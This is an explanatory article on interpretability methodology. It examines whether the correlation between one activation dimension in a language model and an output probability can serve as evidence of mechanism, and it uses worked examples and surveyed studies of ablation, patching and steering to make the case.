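# Correlation between a single activation dimension and output probability as evidence in interpretability

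## What the correlation measures and what it is used to claim

A simple interpretability method records a single number from inside a language model over many prompts and measures its correlation with the probability the model gives to some output. Researchers often use this correlation to support a claim about how the model works. For example, *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports a correlation of about −0.7 in Pythia 1B, a small open model, between coordinate 1668 of the model's internal vector at layer 13 and the probability of its top-ranked next token. Slonski took this as evidence of a mechanism that encodes certainty.

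People disagree about whether a correlation coefficient can support a conclusion like that. Understanding the disagreement requires a rough idea of where the activation value and the output probability come from.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models today are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture as a series of additions. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes something from the current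 vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

An MLP block multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a coordinate of the hidden layer after the nonlinear function, and call single coordinates elsewhere "units" or "dimensions". But Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single coordinate of any component, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses. "Activation dimension" is a safe general term for a coordinate of either the residual stream or an MLP layer.

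After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final residual vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of token $c$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since every block only adds to the residual stream, a token's logit is itself a sum of contributions. A single neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a constant that depends only on the model's weights, if one sets aside a normalisation step that rescales the vector and any effect the neuron has by way of later layers. So there is a real sense in which activations and logits are on the same footing. Probabilities come one nonlinear step later.

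### One activation and one probability per prompt

For each prompt $i$, the researcher runs the model and records $a_i$, the value of the chosen dimension, and $p_i$, the probability of the chosen output. The residual stream has a separate vector for every token after every layer, so coordinate 1668 at layer 3 and coordinate 1668 at layer 13 are different variables. The researcher therefore has to state the layer and token position. The usual position is the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. The researcher also has to specify the output, which might be one fixed token, the correct answer to each question, or whichever token the model ranks highest. Slonski used the top-ranked token, which makes $p_i$ a measure of the model's confidence whether or not the model is right.

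The Pearson correlation of the two columns is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the mean activation and mean probability. In an invented example with six prompts, the activation rises from 1 to 6 and the probability of the answer rises from 0.10 to 0.80, with $\bar{a} = 3.5$ and $\bar{p} = 0.40$.

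| Activation | Probability | Activation minus mean | Probability minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.5 | −0.30 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.5 | −0.20 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.000 |

The products add up to 2.45. The squared deviations add up to 17.5 for the activation and 0.355 for the probability, so $r = 2.45 / \sqrt{17.5 \times 0.355}$, or about 0.98.

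Multiplying every activation by 100 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so $r$ is still 0.98. But the slope of the best-fitting line falls from 0.14 of probability per unit of activation to 0.0014. The coefficient measures how closely the points lie along a straight line, regardless of its slope, so it is not an effect size. A dimension whose full range goes with a shift in output probability from 0.500 to 0.501 can have the same $r$ as one whose full range goes with a shift from 0.1 to 0.9.

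In real models, the correlation can be high even when the slope is tiny. For one prompt at a time, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted a randomly chosen neuron's activation up and down in small steps and correlated the size of the shift with the resulting change in the probability of the correct token. In Llama2-7B, about 97% of the sampled neurons reached an absolute $r$ of 0.95 or more for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. Yet each neuron hardly changed the output on its own, and sizeable changes appeared only when more than about a thousand were shifted together. This coefficient measures the effect of changing a neuron within one prompt, whereas Slonski's is computed across prompts without changing the model.

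A coefficient near zero is just as easy to misread. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses $r$ to compare real neuron activations with simulated ones, notes that zero means no *linear* correlation. For example, if activations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 go with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then $r$ is exactly zero, even though the activation determines the probability in these data.

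Part of the method's appeal is that it takes little compute and storage. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) correlated the activations of neurons in one model with those of neurons in another over 100 million tokens. Storing all the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, but the formula requires only running totals. The same arithmetic works for activations and output probabilities, so a researcher can compute an $r$ for every dimension of a model in one pass over the data.

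### Probability, log-probability or logit

The same activations can give quite different correlation coefficients depending on the scale used for output probability. The useful scale here is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives from the softmax that the log-odds of a class equal its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay fixed therefore raises its log-odds by exactly 1, whatever their starting value.

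Output probability does not change by a fixed amount for each added logit. Adding one logit raises a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example, in which two logits can add 1 percentage point or 40 depending on the baseline. Because probability saturates near 1, a linear relation between activation and log-odds becomes a curved relation between activation and probability.

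This can make the coefficient misleading, because a dimension with a steeper relation to the log-odds can have a lower correlation with the probability. Suppose the activation again runs from 1 to 6, and the log-odds of the answer rise linearly with it from 0 to 5. The correlation is 1 with the log-odds and 0.91 with the probability. If the relation is twice as steep, so that the log-odds run from 0 to 10, the correlation with the log-odds is still 1, but the correlation with the probability drops to 0.77 because the probability is now above 0.98 on four of the six prompts.

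Log-probability spreads out small probabilities well, but like plain probability, it flattens near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the natural log-probability by just 0.01. The log-odds change by about 9.2. Plain probability also loses detail near zero. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, observes that logits can reveal a component that pushes an answer down, whereas after the softmax that answer and an average one may both have probabilities near zero.

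Raw logits are also flawed, especially for comparisons across prompts, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two prompts with identical output probabilities can therefore have different logits for the same token. Taking the difference between two tokens' logits removes the constant, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when metrics disagree. However, the difference can increase just because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise.

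The choice between probability and logit difference can alter a paper's findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both to score the same interventions on the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. Probability made the last token of the sentence's subject look considerably more important than logit difference did. Those results came from interventions, but the same softmax nonlinearity applies to correlations. There may be good reason to prefer plain probability when studying confidence itself, but there is much less reason when studying what a dimension adds to the computation. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since the model produces the logits anyway.

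### Three claims

Researchers use this kind of correlation coefficient to support three claims that need different evidence: that the dimension predicts the output, that it carries information about the output, and that the model uses it to produce the output.

The prediction claim is the easiest to test. It requires the correlation to hold on prompts that were not used to find it and, if the claim is meant to apply more broadly, on prompts of a different kind. It implies nothing about causes. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends prediction as a goal in its own right by analogy to genetics, where correlational studies can link inherited traits such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers. The argument is sound, but predicting output probability is of little use on its own, because anyone who can read the model's activations can usually read the probability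 as well. A dimension that predicts it is interesting mainly if it does so early in the computation or helps explain how the probability arises.

The information claim is harder to define. In a weak statistical sense, any reliable correlation means that the activation carries information about the output. Authors generally mean something more specific, for instance that the dimension encodes the model's confidence and not some other feature of the text that accompanies confidence. Supporting that claim requires prompts in which confidence and the other feature vary separately. Slonski ran into this problem when looking for activations that mark memorised text. Some of them tracked a broader property, such as certainty, of which memorisation was only a part. Slonski therefore added passages with repetition, pattern matching and recalled knowledge, labelled them as not memorised, and discarded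 activations that also responded to them.

The correlation could also come from a confound, a property of the prompts that affects both the activation and the output probability. For example, if half the prompts are famous quotations and the other half are newly written prose, familiarity could raise both numbers on the quotations. They would then correlate even if neither affected the other.

The mechanism claim is that the model uses the dimension, so that changing it would change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correlation across prompts cannot distinguish this from a confound. Testing the claim requires an intervention. In ablation, one such intervention, the experimenter replaces an activation with zero, its average or a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. If nothing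 changes, the output may not have depended on the dimension for that prompt, or another component may have compensated for the change.

Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another run on a different prompt. For example, one can copy an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and measure how far the logits move from Rome towards Paris.

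*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) includes a test of the mechanism claim. It studies a model that fills in number puzzles. The researchers suspected that particular neurons in the final layer commit the model to a digit in a cell where only one digit is possible. They collected 1,000 boards with two such cells and set the neurons for one cell to their average values. The correct digit's logit for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell, which served as a control on the same board, rose by only 0.66. If the other logits stayed the same, a fall of 11.4 would divide the digit's odds by roughly 90,000, but a probability can't fall below zero, so the effect looks much smaller on that scale.

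Published papers do not always keep the three claims apart. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They graded the claims largely by verb, counting "encodes" or "mediates" as a causal commitment, and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide an example with a closely related measure in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. They trained a short string of artificial input vectors for each task and correlated each neuron's activation on those vectors with some quantity for each example. On an arithmetic task, the quantity was the model's loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct completion. The ten examples with the lowest activation on the selected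 neuron were all multiplication questions answerable from the last digit alone. This is a finding about what the neuron tracks, but the paper's abstract describes neurons that "drive" skills, while its limitations section leaves causality to future work.

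## The case for a strong correlation as evidence

Most researchers who report these correlations know that they don't prove causation, but have good reasons to use them. The most obvious is that correlations take much less compute than ablations. Ablating each neuron separately in a model with 100,000 neurons takes about 100,000 extra runs for every prompt, while correlating all of them with the output takes a single pass over the data.

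Because a correlation is easy to compute, researchers can measure it over millions of tokens of ordinary text, including kinds of text that nobody would have thought to test. A patching experiment, by contrast, usually starts from a pair of prompts written to differ in a single word, and its result may hold for little beyond that pair.

Recording activations also leaves the model undisturbed, so each activation appears alongside those that normally accompany it. Setting a neuron to zero may put later layers into a state they never reach on real text, and some of the resulting damage may occur because that state is unusual.

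If a model relies on a dimension to raise the probability of a token, then prompts with a high activation will tend to be prompts with a high probability, unless another component cancels the effect. There is no such reason to expect a correlation for a dimension picked at random. A strong correlation should therefore raise one's confidence that the model relies on the dimension, even if not by much. Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 dimensions matter to some output, and that 80% of those 100 have an absolute $r$ above 0.5, compared with 5% of the rest. A researcher who keeps only the dimensions above 0.5 will have 80 that matter and 495 that don't. The share that matter rises from 1% to 14%, and the researcher has 575 interventions to run instead of 10,000.

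These numbers are invented. To test whether real models behave this way, researchers have to measure the correlation first and then intervene. Several groups have done this, but they correlated activations with something other than output probability, so their results support the method only by analogy.

### Coordinates that recur across separately trained models

In an early test, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues trained 18 LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since largely replaced, on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into five languages, with three networks per language, and the other three copied English sentences. Each network's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, represented every word as a vector of 500 coordinates.

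The idea was that networks with separate training should arrive at similar important properties. Bau and colleagues therefore correlated the activations of each coordinate, word by word, with the activations of coordinates in the other networks. Output probability played no part in the ranking. They scored coordinate $i$ of network $m$, written $x_i^m$, in several ways, two of which use single coordinates throughout:

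$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \; \max_{j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. MaxCorr is a coordinate's best match anywhere in the other networks. MinCorr is the weakest of its best matches in each of the other networks, so a high MinCorr requires a good match in every one. If a coordinate's best matches in two other networks are 0.9 and 0.3, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.3.

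They then set coordinates to zero in an English–Spanish network and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked coordinates lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked.

The ranking picked out the coordinates that the translations depended on, even though it was based on correlations that cannot be causal. Two coordinates in different networks cannot influence each other, so any correlation between them must come from the sentences that both networks read. However, zeroing a coordinate does little if its value is always close to zero, so part of the gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked coordinates could reflect how active they are.

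The ranking did not show what the coordinates were for. When Bau and colleagues looked, they found that many of the top coordinates tracked a word's position in the sentence. Position accounted for 92% of the variance of one coordinate and 88% of another, and for more than 60% in eight of the top ten by MinCorr. A translation system presumably needs to track position, but someone who had seen only the high correlation and the damage from erasure might have guessed that the coordinates tracked something more linguistic.

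Other coordinates did track grammar. One in an English–Arabic network was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. Its correlations with its best counterparts were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48 in the three French networks, but only −0.33, −0.19 and −0.03 in the three copying networks. This makes sense because a network can copy a verb without working out its tense. The search also found a coordinate that responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence. Hardly anyone would have designed a test for that, so it is an advantage that the method doesn't require the researcher to name the property beforehand.

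Bau and colleagues also used a method called SVCCA to rank directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates. SVCCA compresses each network's activations, then finds the combinations that correlate best between networks. Erasing five of these directions lowered BLEU by about 15 points, nearly as much as erasing 50 single coordinates, which suggests that single coordinates isolate information important to translation less efficiently than directions do.

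Much the same team extended the approach in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which studied language models as well as translation systems. They ranked coordinates by their best correlation with any coordinate in another network. They also trained a linear classifier to predict labels such as part of speech from the activations, and ranked coordinates by the size of their weights. They call this second method "linguistic correlation analysis", although a classifier weight isn't a correlation coefficient. The two rankings overlapped, and the same coordinates for word position ranked high in both. Dalvi and colleagues report that, in each ranking, zeroing the top coordinates did more damage than zeroing the bottom ones.

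Researchers have since applied the approach to transformers. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 Small over 5 million tokens. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. Because the best of thousands of matches will look good by chance, they then subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with the same layer after randomly mixing that layer's coordinates, which keeps the layer's information but scrambles the identity of individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, and between 5% and 6% of neurons qualified late in training. More than 80% of those that qualified at one checkpoint still did at the next.

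When Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons, the model's output probabilities shifted substantially. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 Small needs only about a twentieth of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to call for a replication. Zeroing the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than zeroing those in any later layer, so that layer may account for much of the difference across the whole model. Within single layers, though, the universal neurons mattered more than the others.

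### Correlating with success, then steering

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) use correlation as a screen for a more practical purpose. They aim to improve a model's answers by steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model writes. They choose the vector using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions, called features. Only a few features are active on any input. Their main model, Gemma-2 2B, has about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers.

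For each of several thousand benchmark questions, they record whether the model's answer is right and how strongly each feature is active while the model generates it, taking the peak if the answer has several tokens. They then compute the Pearson correlation between each feature's activation and correctness. This calculation doesn't use the model's probability for the answer, so a confident wrong answer counts as 0 and a lucky guess counts as 1.

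For a selected feature $i$, they set the steering strength to its mean activation over the questions that the model got right:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|\{j: y_j > 0\}|} \sum_{j:\, y_j > 0} z_{i,j}$$

where $z_{i,j}$ is the feature's activation on question $j$ and $y_j$ is the correctness score. They multiply the feature's direction by $c_i$ and add the result to the residual stream from the last prompt token onwards. One version of the method steers with the single feature that has the highest correlation in the whole model. Another uses the top feature from every layer, and a pruned version drops the features that fail to improve on the unsteered model in a validation test. Cho and colleagues describe correlation as a heuristic for selection and the steering as the causal test, which seems the right way to divide the work.

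The table gives their scores for Gemma-2 2B in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The BBQ questions used here test for social stereotypes when the text doesn't give enough information to answer. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the score is the share the model refuses. SimpleQA has questions with short factual answers, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

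| Benchmark | Unsteered | Single best feature | Top feature per layer | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 ± 0.04 | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 54.70 ± 1.22 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 ± 0.21 | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 66.00 ± 2.15 |
| HarmBench | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 66.08 ± 20.20 |
| SimpleQA | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 3.68 ± 0.07 | 3.74 ± 0.07 | 3.80 ± 0.14 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 ± 0.35 | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 40.34 ± 24.43 | 53.10 ± 0.74 |

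Steering with one feature per layer helped on three of these five benchmarks but did not improve factual recall. On mathematics, it lowered the model's average performance and made its results highly unpredictable. The largest gain, 27 points on HarmBench, is based on only 108 samples.

In Cho and colleagues' lists of features, the highest correlation is 0.40 for MMLU, 0.55 for the ambiguous BBQ questions, and 0.78 for HarmBench. Steering with the single best feature raised MMLU by 0.8 points and BBQ by 2.9, but the strongest correlation, on HarmBench, went with no measurable effect. The model might still use that feature, since steering once at a single strength may be too weak to change a refusal. But nobody could have predicted the size of the effect from the size of $r$. The HarmBench list also has some odd entries, including a feature whose automatic label concerns food, with a correlation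 of 0.75, and one for semicolons, at 0.69.

The pruning step gives a rough hit rate for the screen. On Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, pruning kept 27 of the 31 layers' top features for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU, 17 and 14 for two sets of BBQ questions, and only 5 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In total, 87 of the 155 top-correlated features, a little over half, passed an intervention test. That is far more than one would expect from randomly chosen features, though the rate clearly depends on the task.

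Cho and colleagues ran two controls that provide weaker evidence than they seem to. In one, they shuffled the correctness labels before computing the correlations; in the other, they picked features at random. MMLU accuracy was about 6% in both, compared with 52% for the unsteered model. They call 6% close to chance, but blind guessing among four options scores 25%. A score of 6% means the steering badly damaged the output, probably so much that the model often failed to give a valid answer. The controls therefore show that careless steering is destructive, but not how correlation-selected features compare with other features that leave the model in working order.

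Part of the MMLU gain also seems to come from answer format. On one run, steering raised the score from 52.23% to 56.32%, but forcing the unsteered model to answer with one of the four letters raised it to 55.39%. That leaves about one percentage point that format doesn't explain. Cho and colleagues reply that they kept 89% of the average gain after removing every feature whose label mentioned punctuation, code or formatting. This helps their case somewhat, but a feature with a medical label can still make the model more likely to answer with just a letter, so the comparison with forced answers is more informative.

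The side-effect ratio is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, steering with one feature per layer changed 879 answers, 182 of them from right to wrong, a ratio of 0.21. Fine-tuning the model reached about the same accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, with a ratio of 0.41. In a safety test of different steering strengths on one run, the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 21.9%. The selected features evidently made the model refuse more in general, which would raise a score based on refusals whether or not the model had become better at recognising harm.

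Correlation works well as a quick filter. The pipeline took about nine minutes for 4,000 samples on one consumer graphics card. Selecting features by correlation gave 55.48% on MMLU and 62.06% on the ambiguous BBQ questions. Selecting them by mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships but requires storing large numbers of activations, gave 54.97% and 64.81%. Cho and colleagues conclude that correlation is the better criterion, but the spread between runs supports only the weaker claim that it was about as good for much less work.

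### What the support for Pearson correlation covers

Cho and colleagues rely on *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) for their choice of Pearson's coefficient. That paper does rate the coefficient highly, but for a different task. Oikarinen and colleagues studied how to score a short description of a unit, such as "active on pets". They labeled each input by whether it contained the described concept and compared these labels with the unit's activations, so their correlation is between an activation and a property of the input.

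They tested 18 scoring methods with two checks. The first deletes a random half of the concept labels, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both checks, but some don't. For example, suppose a unit is active on 10 of 1,000 inputs and the labels match it perfectly. If someone adds 10 false labels, accuracy only falls from 100% to 99%, while Pearson's $r$ falls from 1 to 0.70.

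Pearson's coefficient fell as it should for more than 99% of units in both checks. Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, failed both. Only five of the 18 methods passed. In a further test on units whose function was already known, Pearson's coefficient was the best at scoring correct descriptions above wrong ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues study the path from input to activation and leave the path from activation to output, which they consider equally important, for other work. They also say that passing their checks is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be good. Their results are therefore a good reason to prefer Pearson's coefficient when asking what a unit responds to, especially if the unit is rarely active. They provide no evidence that a unit whose activation correlates with correct answers, or with a high output probability, helps to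 produce them.

One of their findings does apply here, as a warning about sampling. Researchers often save effort by taking half of their inputs from those on which the unit is most active and choosing the rest at random. With such samples, Pearson's coefficient fell for only 60% of units when the labels became too broad. A correlation computed on ordinary text therefore deserves a different amount of trust from one computed on hand-picked high activations.

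### The " an" neuron and the test of generality

Studies that correlate one coordinate with a token's probability across prompts, as Slonski did, seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues did similar experiments in which they shifted neurons within single prompts, and the relation stayed close to linear for shifts of up to 10 in either direction. If nearly any neuron changes the output a little when shifted, finding that a particular neuron has some effect isn't very informative. It is more interesting to claim that a neuron has a large effect on a particular token, and that it has this effect across ordinary text. Correlation can help show that the effect holds across ordinary text.

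The clearest example is a neuron in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. In 2023 a team at a hackathon studied how the model chooses between "a" and "an", given that the choice depends on a word it hasn't yet written. They found a prompt about picking an apple on which the model gave the token " an" (which includes the leading space) a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made " a" more likely than " an".

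The team began with an intervention. They ran the lemon prompt, copied in activations from the apple run, and measured how much of the original preference came back. With $d$ for the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the measure was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

For example, if $d$ were 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt, a recovery of 50% would make the two tokens equally likely. Copying the whole output of the MLP block in layer 31 recovered 49%. Copying only neuron 892 of that block recovered 50%, so on this pair of prompts the neuron accounted for all of the block's recovery.

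That causal result is narrow, because it doesn't rule out that the neuron matters only in sentences about fruit. The team therefore ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model and recorded the neuron's activation at every token, along with whether " an" was the model's top prediction for the next one. They sorted the tokens into bins by activation and plotted how often " an" was the top prediction in each bin. The share rose with the activation, somewhat noisily, until " an" was always the top prediction. This is similar to a correlation with output probability, but it relates the activation to a yes-or-no outcome instead of a probability.

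The correlation needs to establish less here than in most studies, because patching had already shown that changing the neuron changes the output. The plot was needed only to show that the neuron and the token go together well beyond one sentence, and it does this well. If the line had been flat, the sensible conclusion would have been that the team had found a quirk of the apple prompt. The plot is less solid than 10 million tokens suggests, because " an" was the top prediction only about 1,500 times, although it appeared in the text about 12,000 times.

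The model's weights explain why neuron 892's activation correlates with the probability of " an". The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and that vector lines up with " an" much more closely than any other neuron's does. The neuron is also near the end of the model, where little computation remains to undo its contribution. Higher activation therefore raises the logit for " an".

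The team then tried to repeat the result by starting from the weights and searching for neurons that align with a particular token. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 was a good match for " though", but the plot of its activation against predictions of " though" was far messier. The neuron also promotes " however", and cases where it was active and " however" was the top prediction counted as misses. So a neuron that reliably promotes several tokens can still correlate weakly with one of them.

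To get around this, the team looked for exclusive pairs, in which a neuron and a token are each other's best match. They plotted the five most exclusive pairs, led by neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i", and all five showed a strong relation between the neuron's activation and the model's prediction of the token. The team had chosen these neurons from the weights alone, before looking at any activations, so the correlations were a fair test of a prediction. They plotted only those five pairs, so it is unknown how far down the list the pattern holds.

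## The case that correlation across prompts cannot show mechanism

The hackathon team changed the " an" neuron and saw the output change before they plotted the neuron's activation. Critics of correlational evidence argue that without this intervention, the plot would have shown very little about mechanism, because a neuron with no effect on " an" could have produced the same plot. This can be shown in a model small enough to work out by hand.

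### A shared cause

Let $c$ be a property of the prompt, such as how much it looks like Python code. Let $x$ be the activation of a neuron that helps the model indent code correctly, and let $y$ be the logit of the token "return". Both rise when the text looks more like code, but the neuron contributes nothing to the logit of "return":

$$x = c + e_x, \qquad y = c + e_y$$

The model's activations aren't really random, so the noise terms $e_x$ and $e_y$ stand for everything else in the prompt that affects one quantity and not the other. Suppose that $c$ and the noise terms are independent and average zero, that $c$ has a variance of 1, and that each noise term has a variance of 0.25. The only thing $x$ and $y$ share is $c$, so their covariance is 1. Each has a variance of 1.25. Therefore

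$$r = \frac{\text{var}(c)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x)\,\text{var}(y)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.25}} = 0.8$$

This correlation is slightly stronger than the one Slonski reported, yet setting $x$ to zero or to a million would not change $y$.

Suppose instead that the neuron does drive the logit, with $y = 0.8x + e$, where $x$ has the same variance as before and $e$ has a variance of 0.45. The variance of $y$ is again 1.25, the covariance is again 1, and $r$ is again 0.8, but raising $x$ by 1 now raises $y$ by 0.8. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, the two versions give statistically identical scatter plots. We can't distinguish them by collecting more prompts or by computing a different statistic from the same values of $x$ and $y$.

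Many real cases probably lie between the two. If the neuron has a small effect on top of the shared cause, so that $y = 0.3x + c + e_y$, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.1, almost four times the true effect. Using the output probability instead of the logit would change these figures but not remove the ambiguity.

### Effects that leave no correlation

Correlation can also miss a dimension that affects the output. Suppose a dimension has the value 10 on every prompt, and the weights multiply it by 0.5 when computing a token's logit, so it always adds 5 to that logit. If the token has a probability of 50%, setting the dimension to zero while the other logits stay the same would cut the probability to about 0.7%. But the dimension has no variance, so $r$ is undefined (zero divided by zero).

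A dimension that varies slightly is almost as hard to find through correlation as one that stays constant. If its standard deviation is 0.1, it moves the logit by about 0.05. If other parts of the model move the logit by about 2, then $r$ is only around 0.025. A constant contribution doesn't explain why the model treats two prompts differently, but a mechanism claim is about what the model uses to produce the output, and this model uses the dimension.

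A second component can also hide an effect by offsetting it. Let $x = c + e_x$ as before, and suppose that another part of the model responds to $c$ by pushing the logit the other way:

$$y = x - 1.25c + e_y$$

The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is now $1.25 - 1.25 = 0$, so $r$ is zero, although raising $x$ by 1 still raises $y$ by 1. Similarly, in a house with a good thermostat, the boiler works harder on cold days and the indoor temperature stays level. The boiler's output and the indoor temperature hardly correlate, but turning off the boiler would soon make the house cold. An exact offset would be a coincidence in a language model, but a partial one is enough to make an important dimension look unimportant.

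If the second component responded to $x$ itself, it would cancel any change a researcher made to $x$, and the net effect on the output really would be zero.

### Which way influence can run

Interpretability researchers can often rule out reverse causation, which is a possible explanation for a correlation in most sciences. Within a single token position, a transformer computes its layers in order, so the output probability cannot affect an activation in an earlier layer at that position. If a study records the activation at the last token of the prompt and the probability of the next token, any influence between them must run from the activation to the probability.

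Once the model starts to write, its output probabilities can affect later activations. The model picks a token from those probabilities, and that token becomes part of the input for every position after it. If "Sorry" has a high probability, the model will probably write it, and the word then affects activations at the following positions, even in the first layer.

When a study measures activations during a generated answer, correlation alone can't show whether a feature became active before or after the model began the behavior being studied. Cho and colleagues, for example, used each feature's peak activation over the whole answer. A feature that responds to apologetic wording could correlate strongly with refusal because the model had already begun to refuse. Their steering experiments test for a causal effect separately.

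### Class selectivity in image networks

Researchers had a version of this argument years ago, over networks that classify images. It was common to look for units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, and to treat them as important parts of the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether they were. They measured how selective each unit was with

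$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. This index relates an activation to the true class of the image, so it is a relative of the correlation with output probability, not the same measure.

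They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss from removing it was 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image set, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

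Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit could lower accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points but lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. They found units whose effects were similarly concentrated in a few classes. Removing one that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

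One of their measures is the correlation at issue here. For each unit and each class, they computed the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and the network's predicted probability for the class, and kept the highest value for each unit. Removing a unit with a higher value reduced overall accuracy less, but did more damage to the class most affected. So the correlation did carry some information about what the network relied on, if the researcher looked at particular outputs.

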